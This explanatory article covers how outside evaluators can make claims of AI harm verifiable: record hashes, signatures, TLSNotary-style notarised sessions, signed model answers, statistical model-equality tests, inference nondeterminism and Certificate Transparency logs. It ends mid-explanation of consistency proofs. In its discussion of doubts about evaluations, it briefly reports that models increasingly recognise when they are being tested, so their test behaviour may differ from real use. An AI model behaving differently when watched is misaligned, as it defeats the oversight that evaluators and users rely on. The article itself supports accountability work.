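# Tamper-evident records for outside claims that AI systems cause harm

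## What an outside claim of AI harm has to prove

An outside claim of AI harm is a report, by someone who does not work for the company behind an AI system, that the system does damage or would do so in ordinary use. For example, a chatbot may give a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, or a software agent may permanently delete a customer's files. The *lab* is the company that develops or operates the system. The *evaluator* is the outside person or body that tests the system and reports on it. A *finding* is one specific claim by an evaluator, together with the evidence for it. That evidence is usually *transcripts*, each of which is a full record of a model's inputs and outputs in one session.

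When an evaluator publishes a finding, the lab can deny the evidence, dispute the method or try to restrict publication. Other fields have responded to similar disputes with tools such as public logs that nobody can edit undetected and study plans that researchers deposit before they collect data. What a finding has to prove determines whether such tools can make findings about AI both believable and open to challenge.

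### Who makes the claims, and who doubts them

Evaluators include professional testers, government bodies and academics. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the nonprofit METR, which now has employee-like access to the company, along with SecureBio and Accenture. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on evaluations of leading models since November 2023. RAND Corporation researchers published a journal study that, according to Fortune (2025), found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude inconsistent on the less extreme questions about suicide. Newspapers also report such work to the public. For example, the OECD incident record *ChatGPT-5 Provides Unsafe Mental Health Advice, UK Study Finds* (2025) lists The Guardian's report of warnings from one group of psychologists.

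Campaign groups sometimes test on a larger scale. Staff at an arm of the advocacy group Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. Users and their families go to court instead. According to OpenAI, a California court joined several mental-health cases over ChatGPT into a single proceeding. Labs also arrange outside testing. OpenAI divides its own arrangements into evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity, reviews of its methods, and sessions in which subject experts probe a model directly.

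A lab may have good grounds to doubt an outside finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a survey of current practice, found that most evaluators can only send text in and read what comes back, as an ordinary user does. Testers told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they sometimes have days with a model before its release where they once had weeks, and that they often share one connection with a usage cap. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) describes red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and case-by-case audits as falling far short of systematic assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute considers the science too immature to certify a system as safe. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that models also increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them,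 so their behaviour in a test may be a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

Critics also question evaluators' motives. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports complaints that some evaluators, including individuals at METR, are too close to the labs and to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. METR says it takes no money from frontier labs. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that its funders include makers of some of the products it rates, but says it has full editorial independence. These pressures can work in opposite directions. A campaign group may gain attention from an alarming number, whereas an evaluator who wants early access to a lab's next model has, as Chan put it, "to stay on their good side".

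A lab's denial deserves no more automatic belief than an outside claim. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Brundage and colleagues point to commercial pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. They add that labs usually grant deeper access under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly constructed system of third-party assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people.

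The lab has the server logs, the version history and the settings of every filter, while the evaluator has only a copy of what appeared on a screen. If the lab says the evaluator tested the wrong model, an outsider usually has no way to check, so newspaper readers have to decide based on which of the two they trust more.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes 400 prompts in the voices of people thinking about self-harm and sends them to a lab's chatbot. The evaluator judges 31 of the answers dangerous and publishes a rate of 7.75%. The lab replies that the answers came from another version of the model, that the evaluator picked the prompts, and that the answers were not dangerous.

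Each of these replies could be true, and each could be an evasion. Taken apart, they contain five separate questions.

A lab can object that the evaluator tested a model the lab has since replaced, or reached the current one by an unusual route. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) treats the API, the interface through which other software reaches a model, and the public chat window as two different systems built on one model, because the lab can add filters, hidden instructions and other safeguards to the chat window. Futurism reported that OpenAI raised this objection to a campaign group's test of GPT-5. The evaluator therefore has to establish a finding's *origin* by showing that this system, in this version and with these settings, produced these answers.

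The record of a genuine answer can still change between the test and publication. An evaluator might paste the wrong model name into a spreadsheet, trim a transcript to fit a page or, at worst, delete the helpline number at the end of the chatbot's reply. A lab that says "our model never wrote that" may be looking at such an altered copy. A record has *integrity* if it has not changed since it was made.

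The complaint that the evaluator picked the prompts is partly about what the public cannot see. Chatbots are probabilistic, meaning that the same prompt can draw a different answer each time. Suppose the evaluator sent every prompt ten times and kept only the worst answer. If each answer has an independent 0.8% chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous answer in ten is

$$1-(1-0.008)^{10}\approx 0.077,$$

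and 400 prompts would then yield about 31 dangerous results. The published rate would be nearly ten times the rate for a single answer, with every transcript genuine and unaltered. This is the question of *completeness*: what did the evaluator leave out? Real defendants ask it too. In OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company objected that a lawsuit had quoted "selective portions" of a user's chats.

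An evaluator can also be selective after collecting the answers, even if none are missing. Suppose a strict definition of "dangerous" (the answer names a method of self-harm) catches 12 answers, and a looser one (the answer fails to direct the user to help) catches 31. If the evaluator wrote down the looser definition before sending the first prompt, the results could not have influenced that choice. If the evaluator tried both definitions on the finished answers and kept the one with the higher count, the reported rate is partly a product of that choice. Readers who see only the final report cannot tell which happened. *Order* is the question of whether the evaluator fixed the method before seeing the results.

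The last reply, that the answers were not dangerous, concerns *inference*, or whether the record supports the claim. Both sides may agree on every character of the 31 transcripts and still disagree about this. They may apply different standards, since two clinicians may read one answer differently, or disagree about how far the result generalizes. If the 400 prompts were a random sample from some larger pool, a standard calculation would put the rate of dangerous answers for that pool between about 5.5% and 10.8%, with 95% confidence. But the evaluator wrote the prompts, perhaps to be difficult, so the calculation does not apply to real users' conversations. Showing that an answer was dangerous also does not show that it caused an injury. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI disputed causation in court, arguing that the full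 chat history showed ChatGPT had not caused a teenager's death.

A good answer to one question does little for the others, largely because the evidence sits in different hands.

| Question | Evidence that would bear on it | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Server logs, version history, filter settings | The lab |
| Integrity | A fingerprint of the transcripts from the day of the test | Anyone who received it that day |
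| Completeness | A count of all requests from the evaluator's accounts | The lab, and in part the evaluator |
| Order | A dated copy of the prompts and scoring rules | A third party who received it before the test |
| Inference | The transcripts, the scoring rules and expert judgment | Anyone with access and training |

### Hashes and digital signatures

The fingerprint in the table is a *hash*, a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a file. If the file changes at all, so does the hash. SHA-256, a widely used method, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. The hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3. With a full stop at the end of the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25, and the rest of the string is just as different. Anyone who runs the same method on the same text gets the same result.

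Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a SHA-256 hash to an unknown long file, so an evaluator can publish the hash of sensitive transcripts without revealing them. The short hash can also stand in for the long file, because there is no known practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. The general method of trying inputs until two match would need on the order of $2^{128}$ attempts.

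In the invented example, the evaluator finishes testing on 3 March, puts all 400 transcripts into one file, and sends the file's hash to the lab and to a newspaper. The evaluator keeps the file private until June, then publishes it. The lab computes the published file's hash and compares it with the one it received in March. If they match, the file is byte for byte the one from 3 March. If somebody had removed a helpline number from transcript 212 in April, the hashes would differ.

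In this comparison, a mismatch doesn't show who changed what, and even an innocent conversion to another file format will cause one. A match doesn't show what happened before 3 March, so transcripts that an evaluator made up on 2 March would still pass.

A hash also doesn't identify who approved a file. A *digital signature* is a code showing that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this content. The signer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that they keep secret and a public key that they publish. To sign a file, the signer's software typically computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature matches both the file and the signer, and nobody can feasibly forge a valid signature without the private key.

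A signature's value as evidence depends on who signs. The evaluator's signature makes it hard for the evaluator to disown the transcripts later, and hard for anyone else to pass off a doctored set as the evaluator's. It is not evidence that the lab's chatbot wrote the answers, though a signature the lab attached to each answer would be. Either signer may be lying or mistaken about the content, and anyone who steals a private key can sign as its owner. Dates need separate evidence because a signer can put any date in a file before signing it.

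### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

A *tamper-evident* record is one in which a checker can detect any later change, even if nothing prevents it. The foil seal under a medicine cap works this way. A child could break it, but the next person to open the bottle would know. Hashes and signatures don't stop anyone from altering a file, so they can't make it *tamper-proof*, which would mean that nobody could change it.

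A hash can reveal that a file was changed only if the original hash is stored where the person editing the file can't change it, and someone compares it with the file's current hash. An evaluator who keeps both the transcripts and the hash on its own website can edit the file, compute a new hash and replace both in a minute. If the evaluator also sends the original hash to the lab and a newspaper, they can detect the change as long as they keep that hash. Transparency logs offer the same protection for many records at once. They are public lists designed so that readers can detect when the operator removes or alters an entry.

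If the evaluator loses the original file, the old hash can still show that a surviving copy was altered, but nobody can rebuild the original from it. If each of the 400 transcripts has its own hash and a comma changes in transcript 212, the other 399 still match their hashes, whereas a single hash for the whole file would leave all 400 in doubt.

### Trustworthy and contestable

A finding is *trustworthy* if a reader who cannot repeat the test has good grounds to believe it. It is *contestable* if someone can challenge it on a specific point that a third party can check and decide. People often confuse the two, but a finding can have either quality without the other. If a government institute with a long record of careful work announced the 7.75% figure and kept the prompts secret, perhaps because they would help people get around the chatbot's safeguards, many readers would reasonably believe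 it. Yet if the institute had made a mistake, the lab could not show where. If an anonymous account instead posted every prompt, transcript and scoring decision, anyone could challenge any line, but readers would have little reason to believe any of it yet, because the author could have made up the transcripts.

A finding needs to be both trustworthy and open to challenge. If readers rely on trust alone, errors can go uncorrected for as long as the evaluator keeps its reputation, and a lab that wants to discredit a finding will do best by attacking the people who made it. If readers have to rely on checking the evidence themselves, few will have the time or the clinical training to go through 400 conversations about self-harm. A large lab can probably also raise objections faster than a small evaluator can answer them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give companies structured opportunities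 to correct factual errors without letting them exert undue influence on the conclusions, but that influence is hard to prevent when the company also controls the auditors' access.

The same standard applies to the lab's reply. "It was another version" is too vague to check, but a third party with the logs could confirm or refute "Your requests on the afternoon of 3 March went to a version that we withdrew on 5 March." NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) covers a dispute in which OpenAI objected that Common Sense Media's testers had not waited the several hours that linked parent and teen accounts need to activate. That objection can be checked against the accounts' timestamps.

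Whoever judges the claim, whether a court, a journal editor or a second evaluator, needs different evidence for different parts of the dispute. In the invented example, they would need the lab's logs to establish which version was tested. To establish how the prompts were chosen, they would need the evaluator's working files and probably the lab's count of requests. To judge whether the 31 answers were dangerous, a panel of clinicians could start with the transcripts and an agreed definition of "dangerous".

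## Proving that a model really produced an output

If the lab in the invented example says its chatbot never wrote the 400 transcripts, the hash from 3 March can't prove otherwise, because made-up transcripts would pass the same check. The evaluator needs evidence captured when each answer arrived, and the usual evidence of this kind is weak.

### Screenshots and recorded sessions

A screenshot doesn't prove that a model produced an output, because a user can change the chatbot's reply with the browser's developer tools before taking the screenshot. *DECO* (Zhang, Maram and colleagues, 2019) describes screenshots as "easily forged". Even a genuine screenshot leaves out how the user obtained the result, which was the complaint in X Corp. v. Media Matters, a lawsuit over screenshots of advertisements beside extremist posts.

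A more careful evaluator might record the web session itself. Browsers and chatbots communicate over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". At the start of a session the lab's server signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, and a certificate links that key to the lab's domain name. The two computers then derive secret keys that both of them hold, and use these for the rest of the session. With each message $m$ the server sends a short tag

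$$t=\mathrm{MAC}_k(m),$$

which anyone with the shared key $k$ can compute from the message. (MAC stands for message authentication code.) The evaluator's computer recomputes the tag. If it matches, the message came unaltered from a computer that has $k$. Only two computers have it, and the evaluator knows that their own didn't write the message, so the server must have.

A newspaper that receives the recording can't reason this way, because the evaluator also has $k$ and could have written a different reply $m'$, computed $\mathrm{MAC}_k(m')$ and saved both. The server's signature is genuine but covers only the opening exchange, not the chatbot's answer. Cryptographers call this deniability. It protects people from having their private messages used against them, and here it protects the lab. A session that the evaluator ran alone is no more convincing than a screenshot, according to TLSNotary's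 *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), and cryptography applied afterwards can't fix that, so someone else has to take part during the session.

### Archives, second testers and notaries

A web archive is the easiest witness to use. Some chatbots let a user publish a conversation at a public address on the lab's own website. If an archive fetches that page, it gets the copy directly from the lab's server, without the evaluator handling it. Readers then have to trust the archive, and the lab has to keep the page up until the archive fetches it. The page may also omit instructions that the user gave the chatbot in an earlier conversation or in the account's settings. TLSNotary's *FAQ* recommends a simple go-between of this kind for public data, which doesn't need to be hidden from the witness.

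A second tester can instead watch the test or send the same prompts from another account. Watching shows that these answers appeared, provided readers trust the second tester and the evaluator hasn't tampered with the computer. If the second tester resends the prompts, the answers will differ from the first set, so they show how often the chatbot behaves like this, not whether it gave the original answers.

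TLSNotary, an open-source project, and DECO, a research protocol, give the witness a part in the encryption itself. In the version that TLSNotary considers strongest, a session goes roughly like this:

1. The evaluator and the witness carry out the opening exchange with the lab's server together. Each ends up with a share of the session key, and neither share is any use alone. They do this by multi-party computation, a family of methods for calculating a joint result without revealing each side's secret input.
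2. The evaluator sends the prompt. To the lab's server it looks like an ordinary connection, although the timing may be unusual enough for statistical analysis to pick out.
3. The answer arrives. The evaluator makes a *commitment* to it, a value such as a hash that binds them to this exact content before they reveal it. At this stage the evaluator doesn't have the full key, so they can't compute a valid tag for a different answer.
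4. The evaluator reveals all or part of the session. A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its inputs, ties the revealed part to the commitment.
5. If outsiders also need convincing, the witness signs a statement about the session. A witness in this role is called a notary.

The lab doesn't have to agree to any of this, but outsiders have to trust that the notary and the evaluator didn't invent the session together. A campaign group therefore gains very little by running its own notary. If the lab ran the notary's side itself, it wouldn't have to trust anyone.

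TLSNotary suggests requiring signatures from several independent notaries, so that a forger would have to corrupt many of them. This works well for data that stays the same between requests, such as a bank balance, but a chatbot may answer each notary differently. The evaluator could instead generate the answer once and have each notary witness a request for the stored conversation, provided the service keeps conversations and doesn't let users write messages in the model's name.

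An evaluator reporting a harm has to hide the API key, the password sent with each request, but should reveal everything else. If they also hide the prompt, a genuine answer proves almost nothing, because the prompt might have been "Repeat the following sentence word for word". Zhang and colleagues describe a related trick, in which someone reveals a real fragment of a response out of context. Revealing the whole response also reduces overhead. TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026) describes a shortcut for fully revealed responses that keeps the response-side overhead constant regardless of length.

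The main drawback is the time and bandwidth required. In TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026), a session with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB response took 3.6 seconds on a fibre connection and 14.5 seconds on home cable, and the evaluator's side had to upload about 30 MB before it began. If the evaluator in the example sends each of the 400 prompts ten times, the sessions would take about 16 hours on cable and 120 GB of uploads, plus the time the chatbot takes to write. A faster "proxy mode", in which the witness relays the encrypted traffic and keeps a copy, needs about 1.6 seconds per session on cable, or under two hours for all 4,000. However, the evaluator holds the full keys again in this mode, so someone who could interfere with the connection between the witness and the lab could insert a forged answer. The lab's server may also block the witness's address if it belongs to a data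 centre.

By late 2026, these tools were nearly ready for ordinary use. TLSNotary announced its first beta release on 14 November. In May, PSE, which develops the software, still listed support for TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol, as paused in the roadmap on its *TLSNotary* page. An evaluator can use the multi-party mode only with servers that still accept the older TLS 1.2. DECO's design covers both versions.

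### Answers that the lab signs

This work is necessary only because the lab doesn't digitally sign each answer. If its server signed the request and response together, the evaluator could give the result to anyone as proof, without a notary.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes how to add signed answers to existing APIs. The server hashes the request and the answer and signs the pair, so nobody can pass off a real answer as the response to a different question. If the user includes a random number, the server has to return it, which makes it harder to pass off an old signed answer as new. Users can also require a signature, in which case a server that can't provide one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

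Chatbots usually send a reply in pieces as they write it, so Guan links the pieces in a chain. In simplified form, with $H$ for the hash function and $p_i$ for the $i$-th piece,

$$c_0=H(\text{request}),\qquad c_i=H\big(c_{i-1}\,\|\,H(p_i)\big),$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. The server signs the last value, $c_n$. If an evaluator cut the final piece of a reply because it contained a helpline number, the chain would end in a different value and the signature would fail.

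Signing adds very little delay. In Guan's prototype, which used a simulated model on a single machine, checking a simple signed answer took about half a millisecond. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a 0.0167% increase in response time for their own scheme, which signs only the fields that tell a software agent what to do, such as a command to run. It would suit a finding about an agent that deleted files, but not one about a chatbot's advice, because it doesn't sign that text.

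Yet Luo and colleagues reported in May 2026 that AI providers "attach no verifiable integrity tags" to their responses. A lab that signs its answers can no longer say "our model never wrote that", and it gets little in return unless customers ask for signatures. That is a much likelier reason than the price of signing. Zhang and colleagues also objected to relying on the server because its owner decides what users can prove and can refuse them at will. A lab could sign answers for paying developers but not those in the consumer chat window, where most of the vulnerable users are.

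A lab could sign a false answer, but it has no obvious reason to fake one that embarrasses it. The more serious gap is that the signature covers only the request and the answer. Guan states that the signature doesn't prove which model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) the server used, or rule out a hidden prompt.

### Which model answered

Even if the lab accepts that its server sent all 400 answers, it can still say that they came from a version it has since replaced. An API response usually contains a model name, but the server fills it in, and the same name can refer to different systems on different days.

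A lab may update the model or the software that runs it without telling anyone. It may put a *system prompt*, instructions that users don't see, in front of every conversation, and change a sentence of it overnight. One product name may cover several models, with a router that chooses between them for each message. If the router sends messages about distress to a more cautious model, a prompt that mentions suicide openly and one that only hints at it may get answers from different models. A finding about "the chatbot" would then mix the behavior of two models.

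Evaluators who go through a reseller have a harder time proving which model produced an output. Guan cites an audit by Zhang and colleagues (a different team from DECO's) of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide access to well-known models. They identified 17 such services, which appeared in 187 research papers. A check that infers the model from its answers failed to confirm the advertised model on 45.83% of the endpoints tested (an endpoint is an address that serves one model). Performance differed from the official service by up to 47.21%. So a lab that replies "that wasn't our model" will sometimes be right. Even without swapping the model, a reseller that can read the traffic can rewrite the answer on its way back.

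From outside, the only way to investigate is to compare answers statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set this up as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. One sample comes from a reference copy of the model and the other from the service under suspicion, with the same prompts and settings. Call the two distributions of answers $P$ and $Q$. The test estimates a distance between them, the maximum mean discrepancy:

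$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]_{P,P}+\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]_{Q,Q}-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]_{P,Q}.$$

The subscripts show where the two answers $y$ and $y'$ come from. The function $k$ measures how similar they are. The version that worked best counts the positions where both have the same character (or the same token, which is a word or piece of a word).

Suppose a reference model always answers "cat", while a service answers "cat" half the time and "car" the other half. Two answers from the reference match in 3 letter positions. Two answers from the service match in 2.5 positions on average, as does a pair with one answer from each. The distance between the two distributions is therefore $3+2.5-2\times2.5=0.5$. It would be zero if the distributions were the same. An estimate from real samples is rarely exactly zero even when the distributions match, so the tester shuffles the answers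 between the two groups many times and counts how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the original ones.

In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers per prompt, the test detected a median of 77.4% of the changes that Gao and colleagues made, with false alarms held to 5%. The changes included storing the model's weights at lower precision to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. In a harder setting that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected nearly every swap of one model for another. It was less reliable for closely related models, detecting a switch between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time.

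They then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights that Meta had published, and no audit cost as much as a dollar. Some differences were large. One company's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the answers. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company didn't see the results before release.)

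*AgentProv* (2026) adapts the method to software agents, which choose among tools such as a search engine or a calculator. It counts how often the agent picks each option in a fixed set of situations and compares the counts with those from a reference system. The list of options is finite, so with enough samples the test can detect any difference in how the two systems choose among them.

In a dispute with a frontier lab over a closed model, an evaluator can only compare the service with itself at another time, because there is no public reference copy like the weights Meta published. That comparison can show that the service changed between March and June, but not what changed or whether the change affected answers about self-harm. A test on neutral prompts could also miss a filter that is triggered only by dangerous ones. To show which model ran, the evaluator needs the lab's help. The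 lab could provide its logs or use stronger tools, such as published hashes of the model and *hardware attestation*, a signed record from a processor of the software it is running.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

The lab may send the evaluator's prompt to its own chatbot and, if the dangerous answer doesn't come back, announce that it couldn't reproduce the finding. On its own, that failure is often weak evidence against the finding.

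A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

Running a prompt again may not reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which an open model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8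 as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A busy server processes requests from many users in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which its chips add numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the output may then diverge. The evaluator's answer can therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time, which the evaluator can't record or recreate.

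The same researchers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding a similar option to SGLang, open-source software for running models. If a lab ran its service this way and kept the old version of the model, a third party using the same hardware and software could replay a prompt and expect an exact match. A failed replay would then be serious evidence against the evaluator.

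Without those conditions, a replay is evidence about a rate. If the chance of a dangerous answer is 0.8% per attempt, the lab could send the prompt 100 times and still see nothing dangerous with probability

$$(1-0.008)^{100}\approx 0.45.$$

The lab would need 373 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer. A hundred harmless replies are therefore very weak evidence that the evaluator made the answer up. They would be strong evidence against a claim that the chatbot *usually* answers this way, provided the lab used the same version, settings and system prompt. Replays can test a report of "31 of 400, one attempt each", but they can hardly test a report of a single shocking answer.

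### What to save from the 400-prompt test

Most of this evidence exists only while the test is running, so the evaluator has to set up the recording beforehand. There is no practical reason to discard any of the text, since all 4,000 requests and responses take up only about 12 MB at 3 KB per exchange.

| What to save | In this test | Objection it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw request | Everything the evaluator sent, including system prompts and earlier turns | A hidden instruction produced the answer |
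| Raw response | The full reply with its technical headers and any request number | The evaluator trimmed the reply |
| Model identifier | The name in the request and the name in the response | It was another version |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit and tools; in a chat window, also account type, age setting, memory and custom instructions | The setup was unusual |
| Times | Start and end of each request, in UTC | The lab had already withdrawn that version |
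| Route | Domain, app version and any reseller or relay | A middleman changed the answer |
| Every repeat | All 4,000 attempts in order, with refusals, errors and timeouts | The evaluator kept only the worst answers |
| Baseline | 10 answers to each of 25 neutral prompts, before and after the test | The service changed partway through |

The request number is easy to overlook but may be the most useful item. The lab can use it to find the same exchange in its own logs, and a court or an auditor can ask to see that entry. When the lab replies in June, the evaluator can collect another 250 answers to the same neutral prompts and compare them with the March baseline. This would help show whether the service has changed since then.

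The evaluator has less control in the chat window, because the lab assembles the final prompt on its own servers and doesn't show it. The browser can still export a log of its network traffic, which contains more than the page displays. A screen recording is also worth keeping, mainly to show which buttons the evaluator pressed.

The evaluator should remove API keys and login cookies before computing any hashes. Otherwise they will later have to publish either those credentials or a file that no longer matches its hash.

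## Certificate Transparency: how a public log exposes bad certificates

Sending a hash to the lab and a newspaper works for one file if both keep their copies, but it would not work for millions of records that strangers may want to check years later.

Website operators faced a version of this problem, and since 2013 they have addressed it with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates behind secure websites. A company can check the logs for certificates that somebody else has obtained in its name. Browser makers have also used the logs to identify several organisations that issued bad certificates, and have stopped trusting them.

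### Web certificates and the DigiNotar breach

A web certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain name, such as example.com. When a browser connects to a site, the server presents its certificate and the browser checks who signed it. The signer is a *certificate authority*, an organisation whose job is to confirm that whoever asks for a certificate controls the domain. Every browser relies on a list of trusted authorities chosen by the maker of the browser or the operating system.

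Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any domain, so one careless or compromised authority puts every site at risk. In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. One of them covered every address ending in google.com, and somebody used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran, from roughly 300,000 internet addresses. The public found out only after about seven weeks, when an Iranian user asked on a Google help forum about a warning from Chrome, which happened to have a built-in list of the keys that Google really used. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier but hadn't told the public. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and it was bankrupt within a month.

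Certificate authorities kept no public list of the certificates they had issued, so Google could not have found this one by searching. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says the breach motivated Certificate Transparency, which creates such a list.

### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose the owner of example.com asks an authority for a certificate. In the design described in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), better known as RFC 6962, the authority first sends one or more logs a *precertificate*, a signed draft containing a marker that makes browsers reject it. Wrongly signing this draft counts as the same violation as wrongly issuing the certificate.

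The log accepts a draft certificate only if its signatures lead back to a known authority. Without this rule, anyone could generate unlimited certificates and flood the log with spam. The log also stores the whole chain of signatures, so the authority can't later disown the entry. This chain establishes the certificate's origin. For AI findings, the equivalent would be a lab's signature on its chatbot's answers, which labs don't provide.

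The authority immediately receives a *signed certificate timestamp*, a receipt in which the log's operator promises to add the certificate to the public list within a fixed period. This period is the *maximum merge delay*, usually 24 hours. The authority copies the receipts into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the site's owner. Periodically, the operator adds the new entries to the list and publishes a *signed tree head*, which contains the time, the number of entries and one hash computed from all the entries.

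A browser that enforces the system refuses any publicly trusted certificate without enough valid receipts. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs receipts from two logs, a longer-lived one needs three, and at least two of the logs must have different operators. Until 2022, one of the logs also had to be Google's own, a rule that *Chrome CT Policy Update* (O'Brien, 2022) dropped. Chrome stops enforcing the policy after 70 days without a fresh list of approved logs, so that an outdated browser doesn't reject certificates merely because their receipts come from newer logs.

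The browser checks the operators' signatures on the receipts but doesn't check that the logs contain the entries, since that would slow down every page. A thief with a bad certificate can therefore use it for as long as the merge delay before it appears in the log. Exposing the certificate also requires a *monitor*, a party that reads a log's entries and searches for wrong ones. Laurie and colleagues designed the logs to expose bad certificates, not to prevent authorities from issuing them.

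### One hash for the whole list

The hash in a signed tree head is the top of a *Merkle tree*, a tree of hashes that lets one short value stand for a whole list. RFC 6962 builds the tree with SHA-256 and two rules. The hash for a log entry $d$, called a leaf, is

$$\mathrm{leaf}(d)=\text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x00}\,\|\,d),$$

and two neighbouring hashes combine into a node:

$$\mathrm{node}(\text{left},\text{right})=\text{SHA-256}(\texttt{0x01}\,\|\,\text{left}\,\|\,\text{right}).$$

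Here $\|$ again means joining end to end, while 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. These bytes prevent a forgery. Without them, an operator could join two leaf hashes into a 64-byte string and pass it off as a log entry, because the string would have the same hash as the genuine node above those leaves.

An example log has eight certificates, $d_0$ to $d_7$. The leaf of $d_i$ is $L_i$, and the node that covers entries 0 to 3 is $N_{03}$.

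| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | $R_8=\mathrm{node}(N_{03},N_{47})$ |
| Halves | $N_{03}=\mathrm{node}(N_{01},N_{23})$ and $N_{47}=\mathrm{node}(N_{45},N_{67})$ |
| Pairs | $N_{01}$, $N_{23}$, $N_{45}$, $N_{67}$ |
| Leaves | $L_0$, $L_1$, $L_2$, $L_3$, $L_4$, $L_5$, $L_6$, $L_7$ |

If anyone changes a character of $d_5$, then $L_5$, $N_{45}$, $N_{47}$ and the root all change. The other hashes stay the same, which makes short proofs possible.

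An *inclusion proof* is a short list of hashes showing that an entry is in the log. Say a checker has certificate $d_5$ and the signed root $R_8$, and wants to know whether the operator kept the promise in the receipt. The operator sends three hashes: $L_4$, $N_{67}$ and $N_{03}$. The checker then works upwards:

1. Hash the certificate to get $L_5$.
2. Compute $N_{45}=\mathrm{node}(L_4,L_5)$.
3. Compute $N_{47}=\mathrm{node}(N_{45},N_{67})$.
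4. Compute $\mathrm{node}(N_{03},N_{47})$ and compare the result with $R_8$.

The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left. Here the position is 5, which is 101 in binary. The checker reads the digits from last to first, putting its own hash on the right for a 1 and on the left for a 0, which gives the order in steps 2 to 4. To fake the proof for a certificate that isn't in the log, the operator would have to find hashes that combine with that certificate's leaf to produce the correct root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

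The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree below the root, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. A million entries fit within

$$2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576,$$

so a proof takes about 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, that comes to 640 bytes, whereas a checker who wanted the leaf hashes of the whole list would have to download 32 MB. For a billion entries the proof grows to 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. The entries needn't number a power of two, either. In a tree of seven, the last leaf has no partner and moves up a level on its own.

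### Showing that the log only grew

An operator could delete an embarrassing entry, rebuild the tree and supply a valid inclusion proof for every remaining entry. To detect the deletion, readers need a second kind of proof and a tree head they saved before it happened.

A *consistency proof* is a short list of hashes showing that a newer log only added to an older one. Suppose a reader saved the root when the log had four entries:

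$$R_4=\mathrm{node}(N_{01},N_{23}).$$

The log now has eight. The operator sends a single hash, $N_{47}$, and the reader checks whether

$$\mathrm{node}(R_4,N_{47})=R_8.$$

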